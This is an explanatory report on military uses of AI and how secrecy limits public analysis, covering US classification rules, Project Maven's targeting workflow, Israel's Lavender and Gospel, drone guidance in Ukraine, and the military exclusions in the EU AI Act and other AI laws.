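# Military Uses of Advanced AI and the Limits Secrecy Sets on Public Analysis

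## What are military AI and classified capabilities?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use, or that companies and laboratories build for them. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) lists intelligence and surveillance, logistics, back-office work, command support, cyber and electronic warfare, targeting, and lethal weapons that act on their own. Some of this software has no civilian equivalent, such as an image classifier trained only on pictures of enemy armour. Much of it is dual use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), a briefing for US lawmakers, describes how image recognition software can be trained to find cats in online videos or militants in drone footage. Armed forces have since turned to frontier models, which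 are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time and also power public chatbots. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered national security agencies to make such models broadly available to their staff "without delay".

A classified capability is something a state can do whose existence, performance or use is classified. The law restricts classified information to people with security clearances because a government judges that disclosing it would harm national security. A government can disclose one aspect of a capability and keep others secret. For example, it may announce that it owns a targeting system but keep secret how often the system errs and refuse to discuss where it has used the system. Most of the public record on military AI is American, and other states apply some of these distinctions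 differently.

### Three kinds of military AI

Military AI divides fairly well by what the software hands over, which may be information, a recommendation or an attack.

Office and analysis tools produce information, such as summaries, translations, computer code and edited intelligence reports. The Pentagon (the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) introduced new rules for AI coding assistants that took effect in September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers remain accountable for code that an AI writes and must treat it as unverified. A person must approve any AI-made change to a function critical to security or safety. Such code can end up inside a weapon, so the office category is not entirely harmless.

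A decision-support system is software that helps a person decide by sorting information or recommending actions, such as striking a particular target. One such system might compare drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images, mark forty vehicles as probable rocket launchers, rank them and propose a weapon for each. An officer then accepts or rejects every entry. The software does not fire the weapons, but it determines which vehicles the officer reviews.

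The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The definition depends on who selects the target, not on how sophisticated the machine is, so a weapon with a simple radar seeker can qualify. The directive does not cover AI that breaks into computer networks, however advanced, or unarmed drones and mines. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon had dropped the word "human" before "operator" but still defined an operator as a person. The change therefore did not let a machine fill the role.

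These definitions bind only the US military. International forums have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds that people debating the Pentagon's plans don't agree on one either. The US definitions may also change, because Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year.

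Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, would classify systems by whether they depend on machine learning, with the risks that brings, and whether they contribute to decisions about lethal force, with or without a human overseer. They point out that the same drone may switch between attacking on a person's order and attacking on its own, and that software which only advises commanders can still affect who dies. Their approach would group targeting software with autonomous weapons. This makes sense for testing, since misidentifying a truck is the same mistake whether an officer orders the strike or an autonomous weapon attacks without an order. It works less well for questions of responsibility, because it groups cases where an officer chose the target with cases where nobody did.

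The public seems to distinguish between uses of military AI. In January 2026, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's team surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six uses that varied in lethality and autonomy. Support fell as automation rose, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the debate about human control uses the phrases "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" to describe a person's relation to the cycle of finding a target, choosing it, deciding to fire and firing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches each phrase to an official American category.

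A weapon has a human in the loop when a person chooses its target. For example, a pilot picks out one enemy aircraft and launches a "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself the rest of the way. The Pentagon calls the missile semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the target. The person may also choose a specific group, such as one particular formation of tanks. But a weapon sent to hunt for any tank of a certain model counts as autonomous, because the person chose only the model.

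A weapon with a human on the loop selects its own targets, but a person can stop it. For instance, a ship's defensive gun may fire at incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches, ready to shut it off, because the missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. The Pentagon still classes this as an autonomous weapon, of the "operator-supervised" kind.

When a human is out of the loop, nobody approves the particular target or supervises the weapon. The Israeli Harpy, which entered service in the late 1980s, flies over an area, searches for radar signals and dives onto the source. Simmons-Edler and Lushenko's group treat it as an early autonomous weapon that is fairly predictable because its tracking function is so simple. US policy does not prohibit weapons of this class. As of the March 2026 primer, senior American officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States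 had built or was building any.

Phrases like "human in the loop" came out of thinking about weapons, and their meaning becomes less clear when officials apply them to decision-support systems. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, describes a revision of the US military's targeting doctrine. Its drafters call current practice "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and anticipate systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the official was describing current practice and the drafters were anticipating future systems.

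Neither specifies how much the human contributes. An officer who must approve 300 recommended targets in an hour is in the loop for every one, but has only twelve seconds for each. Jungherr and colleagues set a stricter standard, drawn from earlier work on "meaningful human control", which requires the person to understand what the system is doing, follow it in real time, be able to step in, and answer for the result. Whether people meet this standard depends on how they use the system under pressure, which a label on the equipment cannot show.

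### How classification works in the United States

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets the main American rules for classifying information. An authorised official may classify information at one of three levels, depending on the damage that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to do to national security. Top Secret applies when the expected damage is "exceptionally grave damage", Secret when it is "serious damage", and Confidential when it is "damage". The official must be able to identify or describe the harm. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify information, it is supposed to stay unclassified, but this rule doesn't give anyone a right to go to court.

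Whether an AI system is classified depends only on the consequences of disclosure. A mediocre image classifier may be Top Secret because its training images would reveal what a spy satellite can see, while a very capable model may be unclassified.

To see classified material, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", which means that someone in the executive branch has determined that the person's official work requires that specific information. A Top Secret clearance does not entitle an analyst who studies Russian submarines to see the test results of a drone programme. For especially sensitive matters, agencies set up special access programmes, which add restrictions beyond those normal for the classification level, often including a list of the people allowed access. The government does not acknowledge the existence of some of these programmes.

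Agencies also keep classified information on separate computer networks, cut off from the public internet. The Pentagon's SIPRNet carries material up to Secret, and JWICS carries Top Secret intelligence. A chatbot on a company's public servers cannot read files on either network, so an agency that wants to use a frontier model there must install a copy on the network itself. That copy may have the same name as the public product but different documents, tools and safety settings, and company staff without clearances cannot see what its users ask. Tests that outsiders run on the public version are at best a rough guide to how the classified version behaves.

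Unclassified information can also be non-public. The Pentagon's coding rules bar all non-public information, classified or not, from AI tools that run outside the department's own systems.

Information can also stay secret through inertia. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a memo that attributes "dysfunction" at the Pentagon to outdated classification and declassification procedures. The proposed remedy is to have AI help manage the process.

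China similarly grades state secrets into three levels by harm, but since a 2024 revision its secrecy law has also required government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could have some adverse effect if disclosed. That is a much lower bar than damage to national security, and it leaves fewer official documents for foreign analysts to find.

### Four reasons a fact may be missing

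A fact about military AI can be absent from the public record without being classified. It may be a company's trade secret, nobody may have published it, or nobody may know it. The reason matters when, for example, the missing fact is the error rate of a target-recognition model.

The phrase "error rate" can refer to several different numbers. Suppose a model scans 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are rocket launchers. It finds 95 of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 9,900 vehicles, which makes 99 false alarms. The maker can truthfully advertise 99 per cent accuracy, yet slightly more than half of the 194 vehicles the model flagged are not launchers. So when a reporter asks how often the model is wrong and gets no answer, several figures are missing, and each may be missing for a different reason.

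An AI system's score at recognizing a particular foreign launcher under camouflage is probably classified, because an enemy who had it would learn how well its own decoys work. *Exemption 1*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, explains that the US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold such a figure if they have classified it properly.

The model's score on its maker's own test images may be a trade secret, because a rival could use it, together with the composition of the training data, to improve a competing product. A separate exemption in the same law covers commercial secrets. The army that bought the model may not have the score unless its contract requires the company to hand it over. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2019 that companies have long named the possible loss of intellectual property as a main obstacle to working with the Pentagon.

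A third figure might appear in an unclassified acceptance report that no one has released. The revised targeting doctrine was also unreleased. NDTV reported that it is unclassified, that the Pentagon approved it in April 2026 without announcing it, and that the newest public edition dated from 2018. Earlier editions had sometimes been released because someone filed a request.

The most important figure, the error rate in actual combat, may not exist. Calculating it requires establishing what each flagged object really was, including those nobody struck, which is often impossible in a war zone. Peacetime scores are a poor substitute because image models can fail badly in surroundings that differ from their training. In one scenario described by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, a model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. It is also uncertain whether anyone will collect the data.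 In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. For three of the ten, officials answered that they "don't know" whether anyone will continuously monitor the project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. But if nobody monitors a system in the field, even people with the highest clearance won't know its error rate there. This lack of measurement adds to the problem that law professor Ashley Deeks calls the "double black box", in which AI that is hard to explain is used inside secret institutions.

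Outsiders can't tell why information about a military AI system is missing, but the remedy depends on the reason. A classified test score can be declassified or reviewed by an overseer with a clearance. A trade secret calls for a better contract, and an unpublished report calls for a records request. If the armed forces don't know the answer themselves, only more testing helps, and an analyst who mistakes their ignorance for secrecy will assume they know more than they do.

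Information can be missing for more than one reason. The Pentagon's published figure for AI spending in fiscal year 2020, $927 million, covered only unclassified investment, so part of the total was secret. AI also had no budget line of its own, and its funding was spread across programmes with general titles and larger weapons systems, so even full clearances would not have been enough to calculate an exact total.

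### Open policy work

Open policy work is policy analysis that relies on public sources and is published for anyone to check. Several kinds of analysts have done such work on Directive 3000.09. Congressional researchers explain the directive to lawmakers. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, reviewed the 2023 version for weaknesses. *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023) annotates the same version for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre had led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 original. University researchers contribute surveys and technical work, and journalists supply many of the facts that the others rely on.

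AI companies also hold knowledge that experienced national security insiders lack. For *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper written for OpenAI, which sells its models to the US government, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures. None of the interviewees was confident they could predict how AI would change relations between states. The paper concludes that good policy will depend on better information from the AI laboratories.

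Some people who write open policy work hold clearances, or used to, and cannot publish all they know. Their nondisclosure agreements outlast their jobs, and the Pentagon reviews manuscripts by its current and former staff before publication. Under Executive Order 13526, information stays classified even after identical information has leaked, so a cleared author may have to avoid confirming something that any newspaper reader can look up. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College, one of Simmons-Edler's co-authors, attaches the usual notice that the views in their paper are not the government's. Readers cannot tell from such a notice whether the author has a clearance or has left anything out. Inside knowledge may well keep a cleared author from a mistake that an outsider would make, but readers cannot check that and have to judge the argument on the public evidence it cites.

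## What are armed forces known to use AI for?

The public record as of December 2026 shows armed forces using AI for tasks ranging from filling in travel forms to steering a drone into a tank. The evidence varies widely. Named officials have described some uses at public events, while the evidence for others comes from a few unnamed officers or from a circuit board that the other side recovered from wreckage. The American record is by far the fullest.

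### Office work and the AI Acceleration Strategy

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's portal to commercial chatbots. It opened to a workforce of more than 3 million in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). All three are approved for sensitive but unclassified data. Staff use them for planning documents, logistics, administration and repetitive tasks such as travel forms.

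The usage figures come from official statements. In a May 2026 press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, Department of War officials reported 1.3 million users and "tens of millions of prompts" in five months. That is about 15 to 75 prompts per person, or less than one per working day. Officials also wrote that the tools cut many tasks "from months to days", but gave no example. An unnamed official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that staff may not hand in work unless they have run it through AI at least once. Such a rule raises the usage count even if the work doesn't improve.

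The portal is one of seven projects in the AI Acceleration Strategy, which Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. His memo lists three projects for fighting, two for intelligence and two for office work (Department of War, 2026). Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to test ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Ender's Foundry builds simulations, and Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence about an enemy into weapons within hours. Enterprise Agents covers AI agents for office work. Hegseth described Project Grant only as moving deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results", which does not explain what the software does.

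Hegseth also ordered faster work on "special initiatives outlined in classified annexes", and sent one such annex separately with the memo. The public does not know how many initiatives the annexes contain or what they are for, so it cannot tell how much the list of seven named projects leaves out.

In the memo's unclassified text, Hegseth said he wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo is good evidence of the Pentagon's intentions, but less so of what it has built.

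### Commercial models on classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to run commercial AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense (2026), a trade publication, reported that the morning's press release named seven companies (Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX) and that Oracle joined them later that day. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which holds data up to Secret, and at the more restricted Level 7. Officials said the models would help combine data and "augment warfighter decision-making".

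The contracts are not public. Warren (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth in July that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of them except that they permit "lawful operational use". She asked for the full terms and the tests the Pentagon uses to compare models. She also asked whether it uses AI at any stage of target selection, and why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public.

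Some answers have come from officials' passing remarks. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on these networks, and the Pentagon decided to replace it after a dispute over limits on its use. In September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that all the work on the Maven Smart System, the military's main targeting software, had moved to other companies' models "months ago". He added that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either. Michael thus publicly identified two suppliers of a classified targeting system, but he did not say what each model does there.

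The same networks may soon hold models with no public equivalent. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, Michael's deputy, told a conference that the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. Mazol wants Congress to pay for government-owned centres under a programme called AI Arsenal.

### Intelligence analysis

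Armed forces collect far more imagery than people can look at. A satellite company's chief technology officer said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 so that software could scan drone video before people reviewed it.

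Much of what outsiders know about the project comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who interviewed hundreds of people for her 2026 book *Project Maven*. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews the book and retells the project's history. The first algorithms went to Somalia in 2017, where special operators found them useless and disconnected them. More than half the detections were wrong. But during one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed.

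After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, American soldiers used Maven to find Russian equipment and passed the locations to Ukraine as "points of interest", a phrase chosen to avoid the word "target". They shared 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day.

Language models have since added a different kind of analysis. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until 2025, told Manson that the models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. They can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, says the military used Claude to simulate battlefield scenarios. News reports also say Claude was used, through an unidentified Palantir system, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in early 2026, but what it contributed is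 unknown.

The geospatial agency, which is part of both the Pentagon and the intelligence community, ran much of Maven until this year. Far less public information exists about how other intelligence agencies use AI.

### How the Maven Smart System works

The Maven Smart System is a decision-support system built by the data company Palantir. Public demonstrations show most of the steps it uses to process a strike. CSIS also reviewed unpublished Palantir documents, and *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) drew on interviews with soldiers and contractors and a visit to an exercise. The steps are roughly as follows.

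1. The software gathers data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and other sources, and places it on one map. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models, which are trained to recognise objects in images, search the pictures for things such as tanks and launchers. A yellow box marks each possible target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and places that soldiers may not strike, such as hospitals.
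3. A person checks the model's label and accepts or rejects it.
4. For an accepted target, another algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. The request goes up the chain of command. If a commander approves, the user sends the order from the same screen.
6. Analysts watch the result through the same sensors and record the damage.

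The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Language models assist at several points, for example by answering typed questions or suggesting courses of action. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson distinguished language models, which speed up the decisions, from computer vision, which finds objects in the pictures. Much coverage blurs this distinction.

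Palantir says people select and approve every target, but their part can be small. One officer described the work to Manson as agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who expanded Maven's use for Ukraine, agreed with Manson that the system is a weapon and expected all of it to become automated.

Maven has spread quickly. Mazol put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). NATO bought its own version in 2025. A memo obtained by Reuters ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with stable long-term funding, by the end of September, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (Newsmax, 2026). The Pentagon had already raised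 the ceiling on Palantir's contract from $480 million to $1.3 billion.

### Where Maven's numbers come from

Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to a February 2024 Bloomberg story summarised in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* on the DeepLearning.AI site. The system did worse outside the deserts that dominated its training images. The 60 per cent figure still appears in coverage of the Iran war, including in Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, which cites it as the result of US military testing as of 2024.

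The figure is therefore old, and it covers only the recognition step. It leaves out how many false alarms the models raised and how many mistakes the human check then caught. It also can't be compared with the early Somalia result to show progress, because that result measured wrong detections and this figure measures correct identifications. Developers have retrained the models many times since, and no comparable score is public for the version used against Iran.

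Target counts are better sourced but easy to misread. Central Command announced that it struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began around the end of February 2026. Stanley later said that Maven had helped to strike 13,000 in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, so the first day was exceptional, probably in part because planners prepare target lists before a war. Neither Central Command nor Stanley said how many of the targets an algorithm had found, as opposed to those that people had chosen from older intelligence and only processed through Maven.

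CSIS called the opening day of the Iran war a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. According to the site TechYes, Manson's book reports an official's claim that the technology took the United States from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that language models raised this to as many as 5,000. CSIS attributes matching multipliers, tenfold and then fivefold, to an anonymous official of the geospatial agency. These look like two versions of one person's estimate, so they should count as one piece of evidence. No figure announced for the war comes near 5,000 strikes in a day.

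The figure of 1,000 an hour also changed meaning between reports, from a goal for human decisions to a claim about software output. Probasco reported in 2024 that army leaders hoped units would one day make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. Two years later, Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* quoted Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, via another outlet, as saying that Maven can generate 1,000 recommendations an hour.

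Probasco is also the source for the comparison between 20 people using Maven and a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The smaller group matched the larger one's performance, but in exercises rather than combat. Tech Brew has since applied the figure of 20 to Iran, qualifying the claim with "apparently".

Combat use is well attested. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, confirmed to Bloomberg in 2024 that the algorithms had helped to find targets in the Middle East. OODA Loop, which reproduces part of the story, mentions rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea. However, many of the details, including the 60 per cent, the 179 sources and the 267 points of interest, reached the public through a single reporter, Manson, which weakens the evidence. Kraus found her reporting even-handed but wondered whether some sources had given her a curated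 view.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's best-known targeting systems are the Gospel and Lavender. The Gospel searches surveillance data for buildings, equipment and people that may belong to an enemy, and recommends targets to an analyst. The Israeli army confirmed that the Gospel exists by describing it on its own website in November 2023.

The Gospel is often said to have raised Israel's output of targets from about 50 a year to 100 a day. The figures come from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, who gave them to the news site Ynet in 2023, before the war in Gaza began that October. He was talking about the 11-day war of May 2021, and added that Israel attacked about half of the targets. Taken literally, the figures amount to a more than 700-fold increase, but they compare a past yearly output with a daily rate during a war, when many more analysts are presumably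 at work and commanders want targets at once. The Gospel may have sped up the work greatly, but the figures can't be used to measure by how much.

Lavender is much more contested. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender rated people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known militants and had marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten.

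The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides accept that the database exists, but they disagree about whether it produced judgements and whether officers relied on them. Outsiders would need the system's records to settle this, and Israel has not released them.

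### Weapon guidance

The clearest evidence of AI inside weapons comes from Ukraine. Most of its small attack drones need a pilot to steer them by live video, and Russian jamming often cuts the link as the drone nears its target. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, software on the drone tracks it from frame to frame, and the drone steers itself over the final few hundred metres even if the signal fails. The weapon is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions because a person chose the vehicle.

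Manufacturers advertise these modules openly, and contracts confirm large orders. In July 2025 Auterion said it would supply 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine under a Pentagon contract. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that year that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Her estimate comes from the field, not a controlled trial, and conditions at the front change every few months.

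American work on drones that choose targets themselves seems to have gone less smoothly. Manson reported on two secret or little-known projects: Goalkeeper, an aerial drone launched from ships, and Whiplash, which turns jet skis into weapons. Developers tested early versions in Ukraine and on the Black Sea. They also adapted Maven's algorithms to recognise Chinese destroyers, and the adapted algorithms worked some of the time. According to Manson, automatic target recognition on these drones has not succeeded, partly because fitting the software to many different drones is hard and the algorithms arrive late. Kraus notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request includes $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, so the effort is not over.

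The best evidence of Russia's use of AI is captured hardware. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone called the V2U, which carried a computer based on an American Nvidia chip and which it said could search for and select targets on its own. The hardware shows that a drone could run such software, but not how often it picks a target without a pilot. The analysts describing it also work for Russia's enemy.

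China has fought no recent war from which outsiders could recover equipment, so researchers rely on documents. In 2021 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Probasco works, identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment in Chinese military purchasing records from 2020, for uses including intelligence analysis, maintenance and autonomous vehicles. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Meta's openly available Llama model into a military tool called ChatBIT. When Manson asked a Chinese official about Beijing's plans for AI warfare, the official replied that it is "very difficult to know what's in the mind of your enemy". The contracts and the ChatBIT research are fairly strong evidence of what the Chinese military wants, but whether units use any of it, and how well it works, is mostly guesswork.

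### Cyber operations

Almost everything public about AI in offensive cyber operations comes from companies that caught someone misusing their products. Microsoft and OpenAI reported in February 2024 that hackers from a Russian military intelligence unit had used language models to research satellite communications and radar, and to help with scripts. In November 2025 Anthropic described a more serious case, in which a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic did not tie the group to China's armed forces, so the group may have been working for the intelligence services instead.

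This evidence is biased because a company can see attackers who use its own service, but not those who run an open model on their own computers or use a government's copy on a classified network. None of Hegseth's seven named projects is described as a cyber project. The annexes may well contain some, but that is only an inference from how closely governments guard such work.

### Which uses are well documented

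The overall scale of military AI use is uncertain even in the United States. The Brennan Center counted at least $75 billion for AI-driven programmes since 2016, excluding secret ones. Project Maven's budget is classified, and for years the Pentagon has exempted the project from freedom of information requests. The public still knows an unusual amount about Maven, but this comes more from officials willing to talk, Palantir's marketing and Manson's interviews than from disclosure rules.

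| Function | State of the public record | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Good for the United States | Press releases and memos; Vincent | Whether the work gets better or faster |
| Intelligence analysis | Fair for Maven, thin elsewhere | Named former officials; Kraus | Current accuracy; use by other agencies |
| Target selection | Good on how Maven works, poor on results; disputed for Lavender | Demonstrations; CSIS; Probasco; unnamed Israeli officers | Error rates in combat; time spent on each human check |
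| Weapon guidance | Good for Ukraine, patchy for the United States and Russia, thin for China | Contracts, product claims, wreckage; Bateman and Manson | How often weapons select targets without a person |
| Cyber operations | Nearly blank | AI companies' reports of misuse | Almost all use by armed forces |

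## Which rules apply to military AI when civilian AI law leaves it out?

Most law written for AI does not cover armed forces. The EU AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention, the mandate of the UN scientific panel on AI and the main US rules for federal agencies all leave out military or national security uses. Armed forces must still obey the law of war, and some have their own rules, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. A company that sells AI to armed forces can also write limits into the contract, though Anthropic lost its place on the Pentagon's networks in 2026 after insisting on two such limits.

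### The EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems to the extent that they are sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to the text reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The exclusion covers both armies and private contractors.

The EU AI Act's military exclusion depends on how people use a system, whatever they designed it for. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, summarises the exclusion as covering systems "designed exclusively" for military purposes. This summary is too narrow, because the Act also excludes an army's use of a civilian product.

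*Recital 24* of the EU AI Act explains why the Act excludes military and national security uses. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties themselves. For military AI, the recital describes public international law as the more appropriate framework, particularly where lethal force is involved. For national security, it cites the EU treaties, which leave that subject to the member states.

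Negotiators settled the exclusion's wording in the last stage of talks on the Act, according to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*. The article argues that the exclusion should have less effect than its wording suggests, because other EU laws may still apply and national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. The EU's Court of Justice has also held, in cases about phone records, that a government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security.

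The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, calls the postponement of duties for high-risk systems the most consequential change. A change to the military exclusion is therefore unlikely.

### One model, three users

Suppose a Spanish company trains a model that matches faces in camera footage and sells it to a logistics firm that wants to recognise known thieves at its depots. Annex III of the Act lists identifying people at a distance as a high-risk use, so the company will have to document its training data, manage risks and design the system so that people can oversee it. Those duties begin on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Act would require almost nothing of the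 company if the model only counted pallets.

The company then sells the model to the Spanish army, which uses it to look for wanted fighters near a base abroad. The Act does not apply to the army's use, whether or not anyone has modified the model, but it still applies to the product that the company sells to civilian customers. If the company sells the same product to both, Recital 24 requires the company to make it comply with the Act, but the army may still use it for military purposes. The Act does not cover a separate version made only for the army.

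Finally, the army lends its copy to the police for a week to search station cameras for a robbery suspect. The Act applies again, because Recital 24 covers even temporary use for law enforcement. The police, as the user, must now make sure the system complies, unless it already does. This may be difficult if the army has retrained the model on classified images, because the police could then need documents they are not allowed to see.

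Since February 2025 the Act has also banned the police from identifying faces in public places in real time, except for a few purposes such as finding abduction victims or preventing a terrorist attack. The Act classes searching recorded footage as high-risk but allows it.

Once the police return the model, the Act again doesn't cover the army's use of it. It is harder to tell whether the Act applies when a police unit uses the model to follow a suspected foreign agent. The Act covers the operation if it is ordinary policing, but not if the government treats it as national security. Recital 24 doesn't define the boundary between the two, and a government has an obvious interest in defining national security broadly.

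### The same exclusion in other texts

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention treats armies and intelligence agencies differently. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence entirely. States also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members, and binds only states that ratify it. The United States signed under President Biden, but signing alone does not oblige it to apply the convention.

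The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The panel summarises evidence on AI's risks and benefits, but its mandate covers only the non-military domain. It could not have regulated armies even with a wider mandate, but the limit means governments will get no regular assessment of military AI from it. The Assembly discusses military AI separately in its disarmament committee.

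In the United States, the White House budget office's April 2025 memo M-25-21 requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to assess its effects. The memo exempts AI that is part of a national security system. By law, that term includes systems for intelligence work, for commanding forces and for equipment that is integral to a weapon, as well as classified systems. Maven is therefore exempt, but a payroll chatbot at the Pentagon may not be, because the definition leaves out some routine administrative software.

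China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public, so they similarly leave out military AI without naming the armed forces.

### The law of war and weapons reviews

The law of war applies to AI as it does to any other means of fighting. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), an explainer from the Turkish outlet Anews, lists the law's central duties. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. These duties fall on people, so a commander who approves a target has the same duty to check it whether it came from Maven's list or from a human analyst.

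AI makes each duty harder to meet in a different way. Distinguishing a tank from a tractor is a recognition task, and a model's accuracy at it is measurable. Proportionality requires someone to weigh the civilian harm expected from a particular attack against its military advantage, and that balance can change within minutes. For example, destroying a lorry may be lawful while it carries shells to the front but not after it has unloaded them beside a crowded clinic. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike, so they have to make this judgement in advance for every attack it might carry out.

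Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, also requires states that have joined it to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. China, Russia, Ukraine and most European states are parties. The United States and Israel are not, but the Pentagon's own policy requires legal reviews.

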